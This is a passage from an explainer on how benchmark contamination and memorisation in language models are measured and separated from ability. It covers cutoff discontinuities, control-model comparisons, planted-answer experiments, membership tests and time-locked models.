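| Interactive programming | Six models | No sudden drop | 322 from all years | Averaging can hide a drop |

DeepSeek's drop on LeetCode is far too large to be noise, but most of the individual gaps on the AIME and the forum puzzles are within their margins of error. Agreement among the nine models is not strong evidence, because they all answered the same 56 recent puzzles and tended to fail the same ones. Opus 5.5 failed 73% of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol failed, compared with 28% of all puzzles.

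The average drop across the nine models is about 12 points, with a standard error somewhere between 5 and 7 points. The standard error would be less than 3 points if the models' results were independent, but Sharma and colleagues found correlations of 0.26 to 0.67 between pairs of models' failures. The recent puzzles are probably harder for models, but the true drop could easily be only a few points, and exposure may not be the reason.

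In these fields, the source of a problem seems to matter at least as much as its age. LeetCode and AtCoder problems from the same months gave different results, as did AIME and HMMT problems from the same years. Both differences are consistent with an effect of exposure. The evidence that problems become gradually easier for models as they age is much weaker. It consists mainly of the link between GitHub mentions and GPT-4's success on Codeforces, and older problems don't always have more mentions.

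## Does a drop after the cutoff prove memorisation?

A drop in scores after the training cutoff doesn't prove that a model had memorised the older items, because old and recent items differ in several ways besides exposure. Some of these differences lower scores on recent items and others raise them. A before-and-after comparison measures only the net effect, so a model may have memorised older items even if its scores stay level. To estimate memorisation, researchers need more information, such as whether scores change suddenly exactly at the cutoff, or how a model that can't have seen any of the items scores on them.

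### What else differs between old and recent items

The most obvious alternative to memorisation is that recent items are harder, and the puzzle and programming results show how easily the resulting drop can be mistaken for a loss of familiarity. Topics and vocabulary also change. In *No News is Good News* (2021), Ngo, Araújo and colleagues trained small models on web text collected in 2013, 2016 and 2020, then tested them on a once-popular next-word prediction benchmark that uses sentences from 2011 news articles. The later the training text, the worse the predictions. Each model trained on only 10 gigabytes of text, which probably contained few of the tested articles, so changes in topics and language are a better explanation than memorisation. Similarly, a model whose training text ends in 2025 may struggle with names and terms that first appear in 2026, even if it has memorised nothing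 from before.

Old and recent test items also differ in how they were selected. People still read only a small share of the novels and arguments published in 1890, while many of last spring's novels will be forgotten. This could make the old items easier, if arguments last because they are clear, or harder, if novels last because they reward close reading. People have also had more time to find and remove faulty questions from old exams. A test builder can reduce the difference by choosing recent works that won prizes or good reviews, but this is a weaker filter than a century of readers.

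Scores can also fall after the cutoff because a model's legitimate background knowledge gradually goes out of date. A model whose training text ends in December may have been trained on polls for a January election but not for one the following autumn, so it can forecast the January result better even though that result was not in its training text. Zhang and Stadie use "recency" for legitimate knowledge that varies with distance from the cutoff.

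Models can also score higher on recent items than on much older ones. In *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) turned theorems from research papers into questions with exact answers, such as a formula for the number of triangles in a certain family of graphs, and gave models the part of the paper before the theorem. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all did better on papers from 2025, after their cutoffs, than on papers from 2022. The researchers doubt that mathematics became easier in three years, and suggest that the models knew current research topics better because they had trained on a lot of mathematics from shortly before their cutoffs. *Test of Time* suggests that similar results could arise because the growing number of papers includes more with simple theorems, but neither study tests its explanation.

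### Outdated answer keys

A model can lose marks for giving the current answer if the answer key is outdated, as in the example of Saturn's moons. This lowers scores on old items and can hide a gain from familiarity. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions whose answers change over time in five popular tests of factual knowledge. By July 2025, the share of these questions with outdated answers ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ.

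Eight models were marked wrong for giving the current answer on between 8% and 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the test. These figures are approximate because an automatic web search supplied the current answers, and human checkers judged only about 90% of a sample to be right. Some answers may therefore look outdated only because the search was wrong.

The effect on a whole test depends on how many of its questions are time-sensitive. Suppose 20% of the old questions are time-sensitive, and 30% of those have outdated answers. A model that knew every current answer would lose 6 points on the old questions, which could hide a 6-point gain from familiarity.

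Giving the model the source text can make the problem worse. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage that often contains the outdated fact. Without the passages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the answer key, by 2.7 points. With the passages, they matched the key more often, by 12.2 points.

### Practice with the type of question

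Researchers sometimes compare older and newer models on the same old benchmark instead of comparing old and recent items. If the newer models do better, one possible reason is that they trained on the benchmark's questions. Another is that they trained on more questions of the same type.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They chose November 2023 as the dividing line because developers began around then to describe adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining data. To compare models that used different amounts of computing power, they fitted this equation:

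accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point on the log scale at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and *α* is how quickly they rise after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

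The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions from other sources, and the newer models' lead almost disappeared. If that lead had come from memorised test answers, training on different questions shouldn't have let the older models catch up.

Newer models' lead on the same questions also depended on the format, which is hard to explain by memorised content. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but gained a large one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. Scoring MMLU by the most likely continuation removed the newer models' lead on that test.

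These models are from 2024 or earlier, and developers now train nearly all models on many kinds of questions. Differences in how much models have practised a format may now matter more for unusual formats than for common ones. If a test's old items used a common format and its recent items an unusual one, scores could drop because models had practised the recent format less.

### Different questions from the same papers

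*Test of Time* is the most direct challenge to reading a drop as memorisation, because it changed the type of question while keeping the source papers the same. The researchers collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers that appeared on arXiv, a website for sharing research papers, between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into questions that have a single definite answer and take more than five steps to solve. After automatic filtering and a check by hand, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained.

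The study tested eight models, two each from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025. In physics, all eight scored higher on papers published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. In mathematics, six scored higher and two scored lower. Across the 16 results, scores rose by an average of 2.19 points, with an uncertainty interval from 0.61 to 3.78.

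The interval is probably too narrow because its calculation assumes the 16 results are independent. All eight models answered the same questions, so an easier batch of recent papers would raise all their scores together. For one model in one subject, the standard error is roughly 3 or 4 points. The results are good evidence against a large general drop, but they don't rule out a small one.

The researchers then made cloze questions from 400 of their own papers and the papers in *RealMath* by removing five important terms from each abstract. A language model judged the answers. In a separate test, they wrote multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia and had o4-mini reword them. The table gives the changes in score from before the cutoff to after it.

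| Questions | Models | Change after the cutoff (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, from theorems | 8 | −5.2 to +5.9, mean +2.19 |
| Cloze, from 400 of the same papers | 3 | −2.3 to −0.7 |
| Cloze, from the *RealMath* papers | 3 | −5.3 to −3.5 |
| News events, original wording | 3 | −7.6 to −1.0 |
| News events, reworded | 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

The drops on the 400 papers are small enough to be noise, because with about 2,000 missing terms, each has a standard error of at least 2 points. The *RealMath* papers provide better evidence. The drops there are larger, and the three models that got worse are the ones that had done better on theorem questions from the same 2025 papers. A general change in the difficulty of the papers can't easily explain both results.

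The study also used o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the solution method. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after their cutoffs. If the original drop occurred because later problems needed harder methods, it should have remained after rewriting, so this result suggests that the models had recognised the original wording. However, the comparison covers only two models and a fairly small set of problems, and mistakes in the rewriting could have obscured a real drop.

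### Does rewording block recall?

Rewording may stop a model from using what it has memorised, which could explain these results. The programming results support this because the original problems require reasoning and scores on them still dropped after the cutoff. If this is the main explanation, rewording an old test could remove much of the score gain that comes from familiarity with it.

Another explanation is that cloze questions mostly measure recall. Sometimes only someone who remembers the abstract could supply the exact missing term, so a drop on such questions is weak evidence of how much exposure helps with reasoning. The theorem questions may never have benefited much from familiarity. People had little time to copy and discuss a 2023 paper before these models' cutoffs, and in the Hubble experiments one copy of a question and its answer raised accuracy by only about 1 point.

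For further evidence, the study used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and 40 papers known to be in that data. For each question, the study estimated how much the model's probability for the answer would change if each of 10,000 documents had been given slightly more weight in training, then ranked the documents by this estimate. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the cloze questions and 17.5% of the model-written ones, and in the top three for 100% and 25%, respectively.

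Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a cloze question repeats most of the abstract word for word. The 25% is more surprising, because a randomly chosen document would be in the top three only about 0.03% of the time. The model-written questions therefore still kept some of the link between paper and answer. Both percentages are rough, since they come from only 40 papers.

Each explanation is probably right for some tests. Rewording seems to help with programming problems, where a model may have memorised a solution to a particular problem statement. It helps less when the model has learned the underlying fact. GPT-4o-mini's score on the reworded news questions still dropped by 5 points, presumably because a model that has learned who won an election can still answer when the question is reworded. The same applies to questions about the plot of *Pride and Prejudice*.

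Familiarity could also raise scores on the theorem questions without causing a drop after the cutoff. If recent papers were 4 points easier for the models and exposure added 2 points to scores on the older papers, scores would rise by 2 points after the cutoff, close to the average in the study. *Test of Time* warns that contamination may be present even when scores don't drop.

### Why before-and-after scores are not enough

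Zhang and Stadie express this problem as an equation. They measure a model's loss, an error score on which lower is better. For a yes-or-no forecast, the loss is the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For questions of a given difficulty and date:

observed loss = honest loss − leakage

The honest loss is the loss the model would have using only legitimate knowledge, and it depends on both skill and recency. Leakage is the reduction in loss from memorised information about outcomes, which is the familiarity gain on a forecasting test. Leakage is zero for events after the cutoff, because the training text was written before they happened.

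For questions from before the cutoff, the test measures only the observed loss, which is the honest loss minus leakage. An observed loss of 0.15 could mean an honest loss of 0.15 with no leakage, 0.20 with leakage of 0.05, or 0.40 with leakage of 0.25. Because the loss can't exceed 1, leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions would make the estimate of the observed loss more precise, but they wouldn't separate the honest loss from leakage. A membership test, which tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data, wouldn't measure how much leakage lowered the loss either.

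Scores on questions from after the cutoff measure loss without leakage, but that loss may have been different for earlier questions. If loss rises from 0.15 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, leakage alone, recency alone, or both could explain the rise. Even if loss stays at 0.15, leakage could have lowered the loss on older questions that would otherwise have been harder.

To show that this happens in practice, Zhang and Stadie tested five models only on events decided at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so memorisation couldn't help. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how much more accurate its forecasts were than those of human forecasters. Four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, did significantly better on this measure in the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in squared error. By the usual standard, all four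 would have been judged contaminated, even though they couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When the researchers restricted all five models to that period, every gap shrank to 0.017 or less, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The original gaps seem to have depended on how much time each test covered, as expected from a recency effect. The result also supports the stated cutoffs, since a model trained on text from after its stated cutoff should have kept its gap. But each gap has an uncertainty of about 0.04 to 0.05, so the comparison can't exclude small differences.

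Zhang and Stadie call the usual comparison of scores before and after the cutoff "uninformative". That is fair for gaps of a few points but too strong for very large ones. Their proof places no limit on how scores can vary with publication date without memorisation, but few people would explain the DeepSeek model's 60-point drop on LeetCode as that kind of variation.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

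One remedy is to look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, a method that statisticians call regression discontinuity. If honest performance changes smoothly with time, the size of the jump measures leakage:

jump = loss just after the cutoff − loss just before it

Suppose a model's monthly loss is 0.140, 0.145 and 0.150 in the three months before the cutoff, then 0.200 in the first month after it. The earlier trend predicts 0.155, so the jump above the trend is 0.045. Comparing the averages before and after the cutoff would give 0.055, because that difference includes the gradual rise.

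The method needs the right cutoff date and similar questions on both sides of it. If a contest site introduced harder problems in the same month, they would account for part of the drop. Looking for drops at dates where none is expected and comparing models with different cutoffs can both help check for this.

A small drop at the cutoff doesn't rule out leakage of older material. Training data often covers the last weeks before a cutoff thinly, which makes the drop smaller. The drop also shrinks when some events after the cutoff were nearly settled before it, such as an election with one-sided polls.

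The jump also measures leakage only near the cutoff, so it is almost no help in estimating leakage for a Victorian novel. To estimate leakage on older items, researchers would have to extend the post-cutoff trend backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this on two years of LiveCodeBench problems. For one version of GPT-4o, the estimated correction ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 points, depending on the curve they fitted and the period they used. Since the method couldn't establish even the direction of the correction over two years, it is unlikely to give a reliable estimate over a century.

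### Comparing with a clean model

The other remedy is to compare the model under test with a control model that can't have memorised any of the items. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. It subtracts the control's change in score from the target's:

| | Older items | Recent items | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Control model | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
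| Difference | | | 7 points |

In this hypothetical example, the older items came out before the target's cutoff but after the control's, so the control's 5-point drop must have a cause other than memorisation, such as harder recent items. If the target would also have dropped 5 points without memorisation, the remaining 7 points of its drop are its familiarity gain, and its corrected score on the older items is 63%.

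The two models can differ in ability, because a constant difference between their scores cancels out, but their scores must respond in the same way to changes in difficulty and to the passage of time. If the target's score would have fallen by 8 points without memorisation, perhaps because the model had more knowledge of the period around its cutoff, the gain from memorisation would be only 4 points.

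A weak control is especially misleading because a model that already scores close to chance has little room to fall. If the control went from 27% to 26%, the method would attribute 11 points to memorisation. Using real forecasts, Zhang and Stadie estimated leakage for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model at 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The change was in the expected direction, although neither estimate was significantly different from zero.

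The method also needs many questions. With 200 older and 200 recent questions, the standard error of the 7-point estimate would be about 7 points if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, and smaller if they tended to fail the same questions. Even with 800 questions in each group, the standard error could be over 3 points.

A suitable control model can be hard to find because it should be recent enough to resemble the target model, but its cutoff has to come before the oldest test item was published. A slightly older model may work for a test of programming problems from the past year, but no ordinary language model has a cutoff early enough for a test that includes *Emma*.

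### How partial recall affects a score

A model may remember something about an event without remembering the outcome clearly. Zhang and Stadie describe this with a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If *h* is the model's honest probability and *y* is the outcome, its actual forecast is:

(1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error, so the remaining squared loss is (1 − *w*)² times the honest loss. Leakage is the difference between the two losses, which is 1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*) times the honest loss.

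For example, suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a 40% chance to an event that happened. Its loss would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome (*w* = 0.5), the forecast becomes 70% and the loss falls by 75%, to 0.09. With *w* = 0.3, the loss falls by 51%. Even a vague memory can therefore substantially improve a forecasting score.

This extra benefit comes from squaring the error, so it doesn't apply to questions marked right or wrong. As in the example of Models A and B, the gain on those questions is *w*(1 − *a*), where *w* is the recall rate and *a* is ability on unseen items, so halving the recall rate halves the gain.

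Rewording may lower the weight *w* without changing what was in the training data.

### Testing the methods with planted answers

Zhang and Stadie tested these ideas by planting outcomes in training text. They gave two copies of a Qwen3.5 model the same additional training on about 95 million tokens, including news-style documents about forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes, so both copies gained the same background knowledge but only one could memorise answers. They randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

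The advantage of the copy with the outcomes grew with the number of documents, from −0.003 in squared error with none to about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. At 64 documents, the advantage was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth. The predictions from *w*(2 − *w*) fell within the uncertainty interval for seven of ten groups of questions. The largest miss was on the hardest questions, where the model used less of the planted information than the formula assumed.

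The jump method detected the planted leakage at the right date. The jump was 0.052 for the copy with the outcomes and 0.012 for the clean copy, which was not significantly different from zero. A false date four months earlier gave no significant jump. The ordinary before-and-after comparison also separated the copies, with gaps of 0.053 and 0.001, but only because recency and difficulty happened to produce almost no gap in the clean copy.

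The size of the jump was a less accurate guide to the effect of memorisation. Memorisation improved scores by an average of only 0.024 across the questions in the experiment, less than half the measured jump. One likely reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model more inclined to answer "no". This did little harm before the cutoff, where most answers were "no", but it lowered scores afterwards, when "yes" was more common, and so enlarged the jump. Planting so many similar documents may have exaggerated this effect, but it suggests that a jump in a commercial model can show that contamination is present more reliably than it can show how much there is.

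### LiveCodeBench and GPT-5.5

On LiveCodeBench, Zhang and Stadie compared scores on problems published up to 160 days before and after each cutoff. The control models had cutoffs later than every problem, so they may have seen all of them, but their exposure shouldn't change suddenly on another model's cutoff date. The estimated jumps were 9.0 points for a version of GPT-4o at its October 2023 cutoff and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the other five dates in the comparison.

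This is some of the best evidence that exposure contributes to the drops on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o's result stayed at about 9 points when the researchers separated easy, medium and hard problems. Claude's result fell to 7.9 points, and its interval just included zero.

Results for newer models were less consistent. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi K2 had jumps close to zero, while GPT-5's was a statistically significant −11.9 points. Memorisation is unlikely to have made GPT-5 so much worse on older problems. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the control models' scores had changed differently from GPT-5's for reasons unrelated to leakage. The comparison assumes that this doesn't happen. That assumption passed several checks for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the GPT-5 result shows that the comparison can fail badly.

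They also tested forecasts by four recent models, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff. In a separate comparison with GPT-5 as the control, none of five models showed significant leakage, but that test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. The planted documents produced gains of that size only at the highest dose, so the models could still have moderate leakage.

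GPT-5.5 was the exception when Zhang and Stadie used a cleaner comparison. They compared its later answers with forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the outcomes were known, which can't contain memorised outcomes. These forecasts came from ForecastBench, the source of the questions. The comparison showed a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, with an interval from 0.057 to 0.124. With the other control models, the estimate was only 0.034 and not significant. Those models' cutoffs were a month later, so they may have memorised many of the same outcomes, which would hide some of GPT-5.5's leakage.

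The finding for GPT-5.5 is plausible but depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it. Similar tests at dates with no cutoff gave jumps of up to 0.048, so the method sometimes produces sizeable false signals. The 0.078 estimate and the lower end of its interval are both larger than any of those jumps. GPT-5.5 probably gained from memorised outcomes near its cutoff, though the planted-answer experiment suggests that its average gain per question could be much smaller than the jump.

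## How else can familiarity be separated from ability?

Jump and control-model estimates need many items with reliable dates on both sides of a training cutoff. A researcher with twenty novels and one model has to try something else. The main alternatives are:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book probe | A title, a date or a question without the text | The share of answers the model gets right | Good guesses look like memory |
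| Altered work | The text with its names, setting or plot changed | A change in score | The new version may be harder for other reasons |
| Instruction to forget | A question and an earlier date to answer from | A score meant to exclude later knowledge | The model still uses what it knows |
| Corpus count | Short passages and a searchable corpus | The number of exact copies | It misses paraphrase and commentary |
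| Membership test | A text and the model's probability for each token | A score for how familiar the text is | The period and type of text also affect the score |
| Time-locked model | The same test, given to a model trained only on older text | A score without memory of later works | These models are weak |

### Closed-book probes

In a closed-book probe, a model answers questions about a work without being shown it. The *SagaScale* scores of 6% to 12% came from such a probe, and removing the encyclopedia passage from the moral arguments was a partial closed-book probe.

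Different probes detect different kinds of memory, so it helps to use several. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, used five to check whether six models knew its material. The models had to name a story from its first 300 words, fill in a character's name, continue a 60-word passage exactly, predict the ending from the title and the setup, and say whether they knew the story by its title and author. Some results suggested that a model knew a story, but the researchers checked these by hand and found that all were false alarms. For example, some names were easy to guess, and some scripts repeated the same heading in every scene.

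Asking a model to retell a story can show whether it knows the story itself or only what people say about it. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) scored models' retellings of known stories separately for plot, theme, resolution and characters. All three models reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare" completely. On "The Monkey's Paw", a GPT model scored 0.90 out of 1 for theme but only 0.29 for plot. This suggests it had learned about the story from summaries and criticism. Such a model could do well on an exam question about the story's theme and still fail every cloze question.

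The result depends heavily on how well a model could do by guessing. If *c* is the closed-book score and *g* is the score from guessing, the recall rate is roughly:

*r* = (*c* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

A good probe needs a reference model that can't have learned the answers, because random guessing may be too low a baseline. For example, suppose a model scores 40% on four-option questions about a novel without access to the text. Random guessing gives 25%, so *r*, the estimated share of answers it recalls, is 0.15/0.75, or 20%. But if a model that wasn't trained on the novel scores 35%, because some options are implausible, *r* is only 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. For a model that scores 60% on unseen items (*a* = 0.6), this lowers the estimated familiarity gain, *r*(1 − *a*), from 8 points to 3.

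A closed-book probe can also miss what a model would remember if it saw some of the text. Llama 3.1 70B recalled far more of *Beloved* when prompted with a longer extract, so a model may fail a question that gives only the title but remember a good deal once the test supplies a chapter.

### Altered works

Researchers can also change the text so that memory of the original is less useful. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark on recognising mock politeness, replaced the characters' names throughout 508 multiple-choice questions. It kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships, and averaged the results of two renamed versions. Four of the five models lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points, while the fifth kept its accuracy.

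Those losses are not a reliable measure of the familiarity gain. *CineSubBench* (2026), a benchmark based on film subtitles, also changed the names of central characters, and scores for writing about the story fell for all five models, clearly for two. The study warns that a new name can also change gender cues, cultural associations and how the model splits the word into tokens. Renaming can also fail to remove familiarity. GPT-4 Turbo still recognised well-known novels after researchers had disguised the names.

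Changes in style can have an even larger effect. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite HellaSwag questions in older prose. These questions ask for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model, and from 48.2% to 41.2% for GPT-2 XL, whose training text predates HellaSwag. It rose from 36.2% to 40.0% for the researchers' own model, trained on text from before 1914. Much of the modern models' loss therefore probably came from the unfamiliar style, although Qwen3-4B's drop alone could easily be mistaken for a sign that it had memorized the benchmark.

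A more drastic change makes the remembered answer wrong. *WHODUNIT* (2025) tests whether models can identify the culprit in detective stories, and in some versions it swaps the characters' names. If the murderer and an innocent guest trade names, a model that answers with the culprit's original name from memory will accuse the wrong person.

The drop in score then overstates how much familiarity helped with the original. Model A from the earlier example, with 60% ability and 40% recall, scores 76% on the original works. If the alteration only blocks recall, the score falls to 60%, and the 16-point drop equals the familiarity gain. If the alteration makes every recalled answer wrong and the model always gives the answer it recalls, the score falls to 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%. This 40-point drop equals the recall rate *r* rather than the familiarity gain *r*(1 − *a*).

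Also renaming the characters in works the model can't have seen would give a better estimate of the effect of familiarity. If renaming lowers a model's score by 8 points on old novels and 5 on new ones, about 3 points of the drop on the old novels are due to familiarity. None of these renaming studies reports such a comparison.

### Telling a model to forget

Telling the model to ignore what it knows would be much easier. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models, using 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' cutoffs, and about 275 resolved after all of them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the models had followed this instruction, they should have had little advantage on the older questions.

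The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get much more coverage.

Reading a model's explanation did not reliably show whether it had used later information. Models trained to reason wrote explanations free of later information 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than the other models, yet their gap in squared error was larger, at 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others.

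The remaining 52% may reflect difficulty as well as memory, because the two groups of questions come from different periods. Comparing two models on the same questions is more convincing. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff was around the end of that year, had a squared error of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, had 0.204. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Its performance relative to GPT-5.1 was therefore 0.088 better on questions from the period that only DeepSeek's training text covered. Some of this difference could come from knowing that autumn's news rather than the outcomes, but the models were supposed to ignore that news too.

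The wording of a date instruction also matters. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that models leaked less later knowledge when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. Instructions also worked better before the question than after it. Training two Qwen2.5 models to criticise answers that used later facts reduced leakage by about 42 and 38 percentage points. But this measure counts only later facts that appear in the answers, and Li's results show that a model can benefit from such facts without stating them.

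Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much of a forecast's stated reasoning depended on later knowledge. They split each explanation into separate claims, estimated how much each claim influenced the forecast, and checked when it first became public. When the models were told to use only information available by a given date, later knowledge still accounted for 5.2% of the influence for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions that resolved after all the models' training cutoffs, the figures were 0.6% or less, so the method produces few false positives.

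Those percentages suggest a smaller problem than the half of the gap that remained, but the method can detect only knowledge that a model writes down. The study also found that when models could search the web for pages from before the date in question, later information accounted for 17% to 19% of the influence even on questions whose outcomes the models couldn't remember. Old pages get edited and their dates are unreliable, so a date filter lets later information through.

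### Counting copies and testing membership

If a developer publishes a model's training corpus, researchers can search it for the work. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) did this in *Reading or Remembering?*, as part of a study that collected 429 statements and minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, from February 2000 to January 2026. An economist might use a model to look for signs of future inflation in a 2021 statement, but the model's training data may include later reports that inflation rose in 2022.

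The committee repeats whole sentences from one meeting to the next, so finding a sentence in a corpus doesn't show which document it came from. The researchers therefore took up to three 14-word passages from each document that appeared in no earlier document, and searched for exact copies in the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an open model. They found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023 onwards. The latest document they found was from November 2, 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

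Exact-match searches of the corpus found 183 of 189 statements through 2022 but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes, so two documents about the same meeting can have very different exposure. Counting exact matches can overstate or understate exposure. A passage may be in the corpus only because a newspaper quoted it, while a document with no exact matches may be there in a slightly different form. The count also misses paraphrases and commentary. Few developers publish a searchable corpus, so this method can't be used on most commercial models.

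Membership tests use the model's own behaviour to detect signs of training on a text, so they don't need the corpus. One well-known test, Min-K%, takes the log-probability the model assigned to each token, keeps the lowest 20%, and averages them. The idea is that even ordinary prose contains a few unlikely words, and a model that has trained on the text should assign those words higher probabilities. For example, if the two least likely words in a ten-word passage have log-probabilities of −9 and −7, the passage's score is −8. A model that had trained on the passage might give the same words −5 and −3, for a score of −4.

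A familiar topic or a formulaic style can also make those words less surprising. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that membership tests barely beat chance on models trained on the Pile. They traced earlier reports of success to comparisons where the training texts and the outside texts came from different periods. A test can succeed on such a comparison by detecting differences in language between the periods.

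Arunkumar and colleagues found the same problem when they compared Min-K% with their exact counts for OLMo 2. They report AUC, the probability that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the score doesn't separate the groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Min-K% separated statements from minutes well, with an AUC of 0.83. But among documents of the same type and year, it hardly separated those the search found in the corpus from those it didn't, with an AUC of 0.54, which is consistent with chance.

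A test builder who used Min-K% to compare Victorian novels with recent ones would have the same difficulty, because Min-K% could give the two groups very different scores even if the model had trained on neither.

### Time-locked models

Instead of restricting the test to recent works, researchers can use a time-locked model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen date. It can't have memorized later works unless its developers let some later text into the training data. Its score on those works is therefore an estimate of how well a model can do without having memorized them.

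Finance researchers built some of the first such models because a model trained on later share prices can't fairly test a trading strategy. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series trained on much more text. Two other models were trained on much older text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one, Talkie-1930, and Luo and colleagues tested the other, TypewriterLM, on the rewritten questions.

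| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Amount of text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | Each year from 1999 to 2024 | About 1.55 billion | 7 billion from before 2000, plus up to 65 billion from later years |
| DatedGPT | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion per version |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |

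Dating the text correctly is the hard part. DatedGPT uses the date on which a crawler saved each page, so no page can contain text written after its date. Books are harder to date because a library may list a modern edition under its original date, and an old novel may come with a new introduction. Talkie-1930 has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced both leaks to long-running serials that the library catalogue dated by their first year.

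Passing a leak test is weak evidence that no later text leaked in if the model remembers little. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gave versions of ChronoGPT a list of US presidents and asked for the next one. No version named a president elected after its cutoff, but they also got 16 of 83 answers wrong for elections their training text covered. For instance, the version whose training text ended in 2016 named George W. Bush as the winner of the 2008 election.

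Tests on historical events have the same weakness. TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for at most 6.2% of events from before its cutoff, and Talkie-1930 did so for 34.5%. For later events, the figure was 0.1% or less for both. The leaks seem small, but TypewriterLM's low score on later events is weaker evidence of this because it also recalled few earlier events.

These models' limited ability is a more serious problem for using them as references. Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a 2024 model of similar size, trained on about 31 times as much text as ChronoGPT. ChronoGPT's 1999 version beat Qwen in 12.6% of head-to-head comparisons of their answers to everyday requests, and its 2024 version did so in 16.8%. All the DatedGPT versions score at about chance on MMLU, so they can't serve as references on that test.

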